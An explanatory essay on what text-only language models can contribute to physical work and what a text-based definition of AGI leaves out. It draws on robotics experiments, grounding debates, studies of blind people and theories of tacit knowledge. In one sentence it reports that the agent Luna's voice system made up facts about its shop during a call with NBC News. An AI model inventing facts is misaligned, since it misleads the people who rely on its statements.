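# Text-Only AI and Physical Work: What a Language Model Can Contribute, and What a Text-Based Definition of AGI Leaves Out

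## What "text-only" means and why forecasters ask about it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict which fragment of text comes next, and it writes by predicting one fragment after another. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A language model has no hands, but it can answer a plumber's question, draw up a parts list or write the software for a machine, and AI forecasters have to decide how much this help matters. Many of their forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability, and definitions of AGI differ on whether physical tasks count.

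### From a typed sentence to a shelf

Suppose someone asks a system that can only write text to get a shelf built. Researchers and companies have tried similar tasks several times, and the text has led to a finished object in different ways.

The simplest way for a language model to get physical work done is to hire people. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop and left the rest to Luna, an AI agent. An agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's written requests, such as an email or a payment, and returns each result so that the model can write the next request. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid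 them afterwards. It also found a contractor, who built the furniture and set up the shelving. *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, lists a body among the things the agent lacks: "I can't physically stock shelves or move furniture". Two full-time employees do the physical work in the shop, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets any agent hire people for this kind of work, though a reporter who tried working through it earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

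A language model's text can also control a machine directly. In *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?*, Makatura, Foshey and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to design a small wooden cabinet with one shelf. GPT-4 wrote the design as a program in OpenJSCAD, a code library that builds solid shapes out of simpler ones, and then produced the files that guided a laser cutter. The cutter needed no skill or judgement to follow the files, but the people involved still needed both. GPT-4 never produced a fully correct cabinet without somebody correcting it, and after the cutting the researchers glued the pieces together themselves, with GPT-4's written instructions to hand.

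In a third case, a robot did the assembly. *Speech to Reality* (Kyaw, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a user says "I need a shelf" and a robot arm builds one from magnetic blocks ten centimetres wide within about five minutes. Speech recognition turns the request into text. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, takes the text and returns the word "shelf", which is its only contribution to the shelf. A separate AI model generates a three-dimensional shape from that word, and ordinary software divides the shape into blocks, checks that it can stand, sorts the blocks into a building order and plans the arm's movements. The checks were necessary because the shelf as first generated needed more than the forty blocks available and stuck out too far without support.

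A language model can contribute far more than that by writing the robot's software. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had Claude and other models write Python programs that ran simulated robots. Here, as with the block shelf, a machine moves in response to text, but the two cases differ in how much of the work other people had already done on the system that receives the text. Any claim that a text-only system "built" something depends on that division of labour.

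Programs operate other programs and devices through an application programming interface (API), a published set of commands that the other side will accept. Some devices have no API. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, joked at a business conference that "there's no API for a coffee maker". Andon Labs also runs a café in Sweden, which hired a barista.

### Training, input and output

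"Text-only" can mean that a system was trained only on text, accepts only text as input, or produces only text as output. A system can have one of these limits without the others.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a text-only model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on a large collection of text, which came to 570 gigabytes according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). They set its tasks "purely via text interaction", and it answered in text.

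The first GPT-4 is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts images and text but produces only text. OpenAI did not disclose what was in the training data, but the model could explain why a photograph of an old monitor plug stuck into a smartphone is funny, so it had presumably learned from images as well as text. OpenAI also gave a set of exams to a version without vision, and its scores were nearly the same. Both versions got 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. The version with vision did better on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, 163 to 157, and worse on a chemistry olympiad paper, 36 to 38. Exams are mostly words, so this is weak evidence about tasks that depend on the shape and position of things.

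A model that can accept images may also be used with text alone. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), a study of GPT-4 with vision, lists plain text as one of the model's ordinary input modes. Makatura and colleagues used GPT-4 through typed prompts, so in practice it was text-only in both input and output. In one of their smaller tests, they asked it for a table. It wrote a program that correctly included four legs and a top, but the top floated above the legs. The researchers saw the gap as soon as they displayed the table on a screen. GPT-4 could not see the screen, so they typed in how far the misplaced parts had to move.

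The agents of 2026 are mostly no longer limited to text in their training and input. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) still calls them language models but adds that they "now operate over other modalities as well", meaning other kinds of data, such as images or sound. When Berman and colleagues connected such models to a simulated robot arm, the models received pictures of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and output numbers.

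| System | Learned only from text? | Receives only text? | Emits only text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 at release (2023) | Presumably not | No, though it can work from text alone | Yes |
| Frontier agent operating a robot arm (2026) | No | No, it also receives images and force readings | Yes |

Some systems also speak. Luna had a voice system for phone calls, and it made up facts about the shop during a call with NBC News. Petersson found written text much more reliable, according to the NBC report quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, and Andon Labs chose to limit Luna to written messages.

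### Why a motor command is text

A robot's movements can count as text because of how a language model produces output. The model has a fixed set of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket, and it picks one at each step. It produces a sonnet, a tax form or a drilling program in this same way, and in principle it can produce anything people can write in characters.

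Much of engineering already exists in that form. A vector drawing that guides a laser cutter is a series of written commands for lines and areas. Makatura and colleagues based their study on the observation that designs, manufacturing instructions and performance measures can all be written as short programs. The building plan for the block shelf was a sorted list of coordinates, with three numbers for each block. A command to the robot arm in *Claude plays robotics* consisted of seven numbers. In the usual scheme, three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how far it rotates about each axis, and one sets whether the gripper opens or closes.

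Engineers can also train a model mainly to produce such commands. Google did so in July 2023 with RT-2, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes as a language model, trained on more than text, that generates robot actions directly. RT-2 is an early vision-language-action model, a neural network that learns from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It was trained on records of real robots moving, whereas a chat model that writes seven numbers may have been trained only on text about robots.

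Limiting a model to text output is less restrictive than it sounds. The model can't produce speech or pictures or apply force directly, but it can act through any device built to take written commands. How well it chooses those commands is a separate question.

### The parts of a robot

A robot has sensors, which take measurements, and actuators, which produce movement. Cameras are the most common sensors. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7* also mentions depth cameras that measure distance, wrist-mounted cameras for close work, and touch sensors that register pressure. Actuators are usually electric motors at the joints.

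A robot policy sits between the two. It is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. A four-legged robot in the tests by Berman and colleagues has twelve joints, and keeping it upright means adjusting them many times a second. A ready-made policy makes these adjustments, so whoever steers the robot only has to specify a speed and a direction, as with a joystick.

The set of commands and sensor readings through which a model operates a robot is its control interface. Berman and colleagues compared four:

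- In direct control, the model chooses every low-level action itself, such as the force at each joint.
- In programmatic control, the model writes a program beforehand, and the program chooses the actions while the robot runs.
- In policy control, the model gives broad commands to a ready-made policy.
- In reinforcement learning supervision, the model sets up a training process in which a new policy learns by trial and error, and then uses the result.

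The model emits text in all four cases, but it leaves different amounts of the work to other systems. If it outputs "walk forward", a separate neural network handles the balancing, but if it outputs a list of joint forces, it has to handle the balancing itself. Readers therefore need to know which interface was used to make sense of a report that a language model "controlled a robot". Clumsy interfaces cause trouble on the web too. Luna at first tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had difficulty with the country drop-down menu on a hiring site.

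The last term, closed loop, describes control in which each action is chosen after checking the effect of the one before. A person putting up a shelf does this when they turn a screw, check the spirit level and turn the screw back a little. The arm that built the block shelf mostly worked without such checks. Its software fixed the list of positions before the arm moved, and the arm repeated the same pick-and-place routine for each one. Kyaw and colleagues had to find by trial and error how fast the arm could move before its vibrations shook blocks loose, and they shaped the gripper so that it would slide into line with slightly worn blocks. Such careful preparation can replace feedback as long as the blocks and the table stay as the designers expect.

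A model that outputs only text can still work in a closed loop. If it receives new readings after every command, it can correct itself as a person does, provided it generates text fast enough. Isola describes the simplest version, in which the AI receives sensor data and sends back actuator commands, and argues that a software update could let many existing machines work this way.

### Why the date of AGI depends on the definition

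Forecasters ask about text-only AI because they want to predict when AGI will arrive, and to do that they have to define what counts as AGI. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) reviewed what well-known people seemed to mean by the term. For the journalists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose, it was roughly an AI that can do almost any single cognitive task as well as a human. For the AI researcher Yann LeCun, it included operating in the physical world. A system could meet the journalists' definition without being able to do physical work such as cooking.

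The disagreement became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser points out that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds the first view, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". On this account, predicting text is special because doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world that people can ask the model for an open-ended range of things. If that is right, a text-only test misses fairly little. A critic can reply that a text-only model can't do everything people can ask of it, such as putting up a shelf.

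Forecasting sites have to specify in writing whether general AI must include physical abilities. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires no robot, and its median forecast in September 2025 was April 2027. A separate Metaculus question about general AI does require robotic ability, so anyone who quotes "the Metaculus date for AGI" has to say which one they mean.

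A definition of AGI that includes both physical and mental tasks can't be met earlier than one that includes only the mental tasks, but people disagree about how long the gap will be. Petersson, as reported by Lichtenberg, guesses that AI will be smarter than humans within two or three years. He thinks it could replace a whole vending machine business immediately, a company like Walmart in perhaps two years, and one in health care in five. These are offhand numbers from a founder whose company sells the idea of AI-run firms, and some of the delay comes from regulation rather than physical work. Still, they show that forecasts for intelligence and for work done can have different dates. Isola's argument suggests a shorter gap, because if general-purpose language models learn to run robots competently, the ability could spread over the internet to existing machines without anyone rebuilding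 them. Two forecasters who agree about how fast language models are improving may therefore name years far apart, either because only one of them counts physical work or because they disagree about how much of it a model can do through text.

That leaves two questions, both about the limit on output. The first is practical: how much a system that emits only text can contribute to robotics, engineering and other physical tasks. The answer depends partly on training and input, since a model that has never received an image may have a poorer idea of where a tabletop belongs. The second is what a definition of AGI leaves out when it judges a system by its text output alone. Training doesn't change what such a definition tests, because even a model trained on carpentry videos would be judged only on the text it produced.

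## What text can and cannot teach about the physical world

The table GPT-4 designed had the right parts, but its top floated above the legs. This may have been a slip, like one a person might make when drawing up plans without a sketch, or a system that learns mostly from words may be unable to know what a table is. Philosophers and linguists argued along the second line long before GPT-4, and some concluded that text alone can never give a machine any understanding of physical things. Researchers can now test parts of that argument by measuring what models have learned from text. The results matter for practical work because a model's plan for a shelf is unlikely to be much better than its idea of a shelf.

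### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described two versions of learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The task is difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, because they have a first language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language, because each definition leads only to more meaningless marks.

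The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, not just to the people who read its output. Harnad was writing about the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He built on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following such rules, without understanding any Chinese.

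Harnad also sketched a solution, which gives text a large role. A system would first form internal copies of what its senses deliver, good enough to tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Once it had enough names of this kind, it could learn others from sentences of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". In Harnad's example, anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can identify their first zebra after hearing that a zebra is a striped horse. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) reached a similar conclusion by analysing a dictionary as a network of words. People can learn new words from definitions, but they can't learn the entire dictionary that way because its definitions are circular. They need information from outside language to learn at least some of the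 words.

This argument may not apply to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was criticising only rule-following programs, and that he wanted to combine them with neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but the networks in Harnad's proposal would have learned from the senses. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad wrote that ChatGPT does not understand language because it lacks direct contact, through senses and movement, with the things its words refer to. He also admitted that its performance was surprising, and suspected that very large amounts of language contain helpful regularities of their own.

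Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, direct their argument at language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can only send back a compliment that B has used before. Later, A asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks to fend off an angry bear, and the octopus has no useful answer.

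The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between the expression and something outside language, namely what a speaker wants to convey, which is usually about the world.
2. A collection of text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it, however many examples they collect.
4. A model trained only on text therefore can't learn meaning.
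5. People keep saying new things about a changing world, so a model without meaning will eventually give itself away, most clearly when somebody has to act on its words.

Bender and Koller allow for some exceptions. A model trained on Java programs, for example, would be given only the code and not what it does when it runs. But collections of Java code include unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. A learner able to interpret these tests would have a partial connection between the code and its effects. Writing about physical work contains something similar, such as repair forum posts in which people report what they tried and what happened next. Bender and Koller could answer that the outcome is also only described in words, but the report does link an action to a consequence.

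Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. None of its five answers would have helped, and one was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also failed five times to complete "Three plus five equals". They thought no pure language model could do such sums, but GPT-3, which came out the same year as their paper and had also learned only from text, added two-digit numbers almost without error. Mistakes by one generation of models are therefore poor evidence about what text can teach. Their claim about meaning could still be true, but it is now much harder to say which task will expose a model that hasn't learned meaning.

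### Can words have meaning without contact with things?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first step of the argument, objecting that Bender and Koller assume without showing that reference, the link from a word to a thing, is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even an ordinary object like a postage stamp is hard to define by pointing. A country could issue stamps made of glass or bigger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because what matters is that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the post office delivers the letter.

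On this view, a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of *f = m · a*, which relates force, mass and acceleration. Most people who use the equation have only a vague idea of what mass ultimately is. Text is full of such relations, so a model could learn them by reading.

Piantadosi and Hill also respond to the claim that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it. People produce text by thinking with concepts, so the text carries traces of how those concepts fit together. Similarly, physicists can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity causes that movement. Mathematical results also show that an observer can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a complicated system from a single quantity measured over time. These results show that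 intuition is a poor guide to how much a learner can recover from limited data, though they don't prove that the same is possible for text.

Another reply accepts that reference matters but holds that not every speaker has to establish it personally. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been there because they belong to a community that uses the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference from the community whose writing they learned from. The field has not settled the matter. A 2022 survey asked researchers in language processing whether training on text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language, and roughly half said yes.

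The two sides disagree more about the word "meaning" than about physical work. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, and they expect models to improve if they also learn from other kinds of data. Bender and Koller accept that text-trained models learn a useful reflection of meaning. Planning a shelf requires knowing many relations, such as that a shelf rests on its brackets and that the screws have to go into something solid. It also requires finding the right wall, but a person or a camera can help with that. For work like this, the definition of "meaning" matters less than how much of the physical world's structure a model can learn from text and how much extra information it needs to connect that structure to actual things. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* similarly argues that if informed people can disagree about the theory,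 researchers should measure whether ungrounded models do worse on the concepts for which grounding ought to matter.

### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth are a natural comparison, because they learn about colour almost entirely from what others say and write. The philosopher John Locke thought they could never understand colour. He imagined a blind person who could repeat that marigolds are yellow but took "yellow" to be a kind of texture.

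Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people. In the main task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. The correlation between the blind and sighted groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

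The low figure for colour is surprising, because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people described their colour piles in a word or two, mostly the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and inconsistent. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black.

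The mistakes fit this explanation. Half the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Just over half the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while three quarters of the sighted participants said skin.

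Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, offered a simpler explanation for the result on colour, and one that is important for language models. Blind people could well be learning from descriptions, but the descriptions are unreliable. The researchers searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for places where a colour word described one of the 30 animals. Only 25 per cent of these descriptions gave the animal's typical colour. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was an untypical one, as in "white elephant". People rarely mention what everybody can see, such as that an elephant is grey. Ostarek and colleagues also point out that blind people probably have to learn from language which animals are birds, so the two kinds of learning depend on each other.

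Omissions like this should be a problem for any system that learns about physical things from text, but a large enough collection of text can make up for some of them. An encyclopaedia will state an elephant's colour even if film characters don't. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, as sighted people would. It also cites work on smaller models, which rely too much on how often words occur together and may answer that bananas are green.

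Their own experiment compared blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 directly. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Half were objects that benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy tale book or fruit candies, and the rest were objects such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers. Individual blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind participants often reasoned from the maker's aims, such as using colours in a book to grab a child's attention.

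GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. It also assigned more colours to objects that benefit from having them, but it was far off for some items, such as scrapbooking tape. Its explanation for the instruction manual began with "Most I've seen", a phrase it presumably learned from text by people who had seen manuals. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. The only certainty is that the model's input and output were limited to text.

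Colour is a good test of what language can teach because touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about it. Language clearly teaches people more about colour than Locke expected. The US National Eye Institute (2021) summarises a later study from the same laboratory, in which people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. But people can state a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when they sorted them into groups.

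The comparison between blind people and language models is much weaker for shape, size and weight, because blind people can learn about these by touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which participants silently acted out words. Blind people produced gestures about as often as sighted people for objects people can handle, but less often for animals and for objects too big or distant to handle. Their agreement with sighted people about shape may owe a lot to years of touching things. The studies of blindness therefore show that language can partly replace one missing sense in a person who has others, while a text-only model has no senses.

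### What text-trained models have picked up

Researchers can examine a language model more directly than a person, because it represents each word internally as a long list of numbers. If two words have similar lists, the model treats them as similar. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues measured the distances between colour words in models trained only on text. They compared these with the distances between real colour samples on a scale designed to match human vision, where colours that look alike lie close together. The two sets of distances corresponded well above chance, and more closely for warm colours than cool ones. The researchers did not expect a perfect match, because people use colour words for much more than describing what they see.

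A model could correctly represent how colours relate to one another and still not connect the word "red" to the right colour. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a model needs to make this connection in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave text-only models a few examples of what "left" meant in a small grid of written characters, then checked whether the models could use "right". They did the same with colours, written as numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, GPT-3, learned the words it had examples for and could also apply several it had no examples for.

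This result weakens the octopus argument considerably. Bender and Koller may be right that nobody can learn a relation from one side alone, but a few examples of the other side can be enough if the learner already has the rest of the structure. Harnad's zebra example works in much the same way. But a grid of characters with a handful of directions is a very simple world. A kitchen has far more things in it, and they aren't labelled with coordinates.

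In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Shaham, Isola and colleagues had models, including GPT-4, write programs that draw simple shapes, single objects and whole scenes. The drawings didn't look like photographs, but many contained recognisable objects in sensible arrangements, and the models could improve a drawing when the researchers asked them to in words. The researchers also trained an image-recognition system on pictures drawn this way, and it learned features that worked on real photographs. The models did poorly on textures, exact shapes and places where one object touches another. GPT-4's floating tabletop is an error of the last kind, which is serious in carpentry.

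*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) examined which kinds of text give models such abilities. In more than 100 controlled experiments, the researchers trained language models of five sizes on different mixtures of text, connected them to a component that processes images, and tested them on visual tasks. They found that models learn two separable abilities from text that later help them with images. The first is reasoning about what an image shows, which comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing and keeps improving as the model sees more of them. The second is perceiving what is in the image, which comes from a broad range of text and depends more on the image component and on later training with pictures. Descriptions of how things look were also important, but adding more of them soon stopped helping.

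All these studies concern vision or space. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared models with people across a much wider range of experience. They used two existing collections of human ratings covering about 4,400 English words. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience each concept through senses such as sight, touch and smell, and through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head and torso. The researchers asked language models the same questions. Some of the models were trained only on text and some also on images.

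The models matched people best on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory ratings, and worst on motor ones. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the dimensions related to vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this comparison as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses, which is hard to do with human subjects because they nearly always have both.

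The order of these results is more informative than any single score. It is consistent with text carrying less information about an experience the more that experience involves moving one's body. But a rating is an odd measure of physical knowledge, since someone can know how to lift a wardrobe without knowing how to rate "wardrobe" for involvement of the torso. Some of the gap may also come from the models' unfamiliarity with the rating scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study by Wu and colleagues in which models did substantially better after further training on some of the human ratings. The improvement alone doesn't show whether this training taught the models to report information they already had or supplied information that the text had lacked.

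### LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old

Yann LeCun, whose idea of AGI includes operating in the physical world, has argued that text provides too little data. In 2024 he compared the data used to train a large language model with the visual data that reaches a young child's brain.

For the model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading for twelve hours a day would need about 100,000 years to get through it. For the child, he assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds. Each of the two optic nerves has roughly a million fibres, and each fibre carries around 10 bytes a second, so the eyes deliver 20 million bytes a second:

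58 million seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times as much as the text. LeCun concluded that AI will never reach human level without learning from rich sensory data such as vision. Even with three times as much text, the child would still have taken in about 19 times as much data.

But a byte count doesn't measure how much there is to learn from the data. By LeCun's figures, a child who lies in bed looking at a blank ceiling for eight hours receives about 576 gigabytes. The filtered web pages that formed the largest part of GPT-3's training text came to 570 gigabytes, and GPT-3 clearly learned more from them than the child would from the ceiling. LeCun acknowledges that visual data is repetitive, but replies that a learning system needs repetition because it learns by predicting one part of the data from another. This is reasonable, since a child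 who has watched hundreds of cups fall can predict the next one. But it means we can't use the number of bytes, which made the comparison striking, to judge how much knowledge the data contains.

The two kinds of data also cover different things. A child learns from four years of looking around that cups fall and that a ball rolling behind a sofa usually comes out on the other side, but not the melting point of aluminium or how much weight a pine shelf can hold, which each take up one line in a reference book. People write down what they think is worth recording, so text can hold far more useful knowledge per byte. But as the grey elephants show, people rarely write down what everyone can see, so text also leaves out a lot of what a robot would need.

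People born blind are the hardest case for LeCun's argument. They receive little or none of the 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, yet they grow up to understand solid objects, use tools and find their way around. If physical understanding depended on the amount of visual data, they should be far behind. LeCun anticipated this objection. He accepted that people can become intelligent without sight, or even without both sight and hearing, but argued that they cannot without touch, which he said also carries a lot of data.

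That answer is more convincing than the byte count, but it is a different argument, about the kind of data a learner gets and in particular whether the learner can push on things and feel what happens. The study by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this, since the models' ratings differed most from people's on bodily action. It does not establish how much of this a machine could learn from video, which shows movement but not force.

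### Physical knowledge sorted by how well text holds it

The table gives a rough ordering. More or better-chosen text could move some of the middle items up, but it would not help with those at the bottom.

| How well text holds it | Physical knowledge | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Measurements, formulas and properties of materials | People measure these and publish the numbers |
| Well | What things are for, and what follows from their kind, such as feathers on a bird | Writers discuss it often, and a reader can infer the rest |
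| Well | How colours or directions relate to each other | The pattern shows in the way people use the words |
| Poorly | Obvious facts, such as the usual colour of an elephant | Speakers leave out what everyone can see |
| Poorly | Small differences in shape, size and texture | People find them hard to describe and describe them inconsistently |
| Poorly | Exactly where the parts of an object touch | Ordinary descriptions rarely give positions |
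| Poorly | How much an action involves the hand, the foot or the torso | People seldom write about it |
| Not at all | The feel and timing of a skilled movement | This is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words |
| Not at all | Which of the objects in a room a word refers to | Somebody has to point, or a sensor has to supply the scene |
| Not at all | The present state of a particular thing, such as how tight a certain screw is | Nobody knows until they check |

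## Advising, directing and performing

How much a person has to contribute to a physical task depends on whether a language model advises them, directs them or performs the task itself. Someone who follows a model's typed instructions for putting up a shelf, for example, can find the right wall, feel whether a screw is gripping and stop when the wood starts to split. They supply much of what the model couldn't have learned from text.

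### Who decides, who moves and who corrects errors

Advising is giving information that a person must judge and apply with their own skill. Directing is deciding each step while people or machines supply only the movement. Performing is producing the physical result oneself, correcting errors as they occur.

| | Who judges what to do? | Who moves? | Who corrects errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | The person receiving the advice | The same person | The same person |
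| Directing | The director | Other people or machines | The director, once a step's result is known |
| Performing | The performer | The performer, with or without a machine | The performer, during the movement |

A performer can use a machine to do the work. An excavator driver digs the hole even though the engine supplies the force, because the driver watches the bucket and adjusts it the whole time.

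Real cases often mix advising and directing. Suppose a surgeon guides a novice through an emergency operation by telephone. The surgeon directs the operation as a whole by choosing each step, but only advises on each cut, because the novice supplies perception and judgement as well as movement. The novice has to recognise what the surgeon describes, decide how hard to press and notice bleeding before they can report it.

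Written advice alone can be enough to guide a difficult operation if the person receiving it has the right skills. In 2008, the BBC reported that the British surgeon David Nott had amputated a boy's arm and shoulder in the Democratic Republic of Congo, following instructions that a colleague in London sent by text message. Nott had never done that operation, but he was an experienced surgeon, and the same messages would have been little use to someone without surgical training.

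A sports coach who can no longer play is mostly an adviser, because players must judge for themselves what to do when the ball arrives. An American football coach who calls every play comes closer to directing, but only between plays.

A paralysed engineer could advise, direct or perform physical work. If the engineer sends plans to a workshop and the machinists use their own judgement, the engineer is advising. If the machinists follow each instruction exactly, the engineer is directing. The engineer could also perform the work by steering a robot arm. In 2012, Hochberg and colleagues described in *Nature* how a woman paralysed by a stroke used signals from a brain implant to steer a robot arm and drink coffee from a bottle. She performed the task because she watched the arm and corrected it as it moved.

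A system that outputs only text could in principle advise on, direct and perform physical work, but performing it requires a machine the system can control in a closed loop. Without one, the system depends on a person's skill, so even correct advice may not be enough.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In the lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim the clever player can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because they can't tell which maxim fits the position on the board. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things are true.

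He supported this with a regress argument:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always means considering a rule first and then applying it.
2. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly, since they have to pick a suitable one.
3. To do it well, they would first have to consider a further rule about picking rules, and so on without end.
4. Nobody could ever start to act, so at least some know-how must not depend on considering rules.

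Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that people often use their knowledge of facts without stopping to consider it. Someone who knows that a door opens when they turn the knob just turns the knob. On their account, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. They also pointed out that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. A ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that they can't do, and the same could be true of the retired coach.

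An obvious objection to Stanley and Williamson's account is that a beginner who is shown a cyclist and told "that is a way for you to ride" seems to know the relevant fact but will still fall off. They reply that a person who knows how must think of the fact in a practical way, one connected with doing the activity. Critics suspect that this reintroduces Ryle's distinction in different terms.

The dispute between Ryle's account and that of Stanley and Williamson matters less for written advice than for philosophy, because neither implies that reading correct instructions is enough to know how to do a task. Ryle's account allows that a reader may have the facts but lack the ability, while Stanley and Williamson's allows that the reader may have the facts but not in practical form.

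The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called skill of this kind tacit knowledge, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is a cyclist who keeps upright by steering into a fall. Polanyi worked out the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it, which is that the sharpness of the curve they need depends on how far they are leaning and on the square of their speed. In modern notation, for a turn of radius *r*, lean angle *θ*, speed *v* and gravity *g*:

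1/*r* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²

A cyclist leaning five degrees at four metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 19 metres. At half the speed, the radius must be under five metres. The rule is correct but useless as advice, because no beginner can work out the radius while falling over. A computer can do this calculation thousands of times a second. Some knowledge that people can't use in written form could therefore still be useful to a machine, provided it has sensors that measure lean and speed.

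### Lasers that nobody could build from papers

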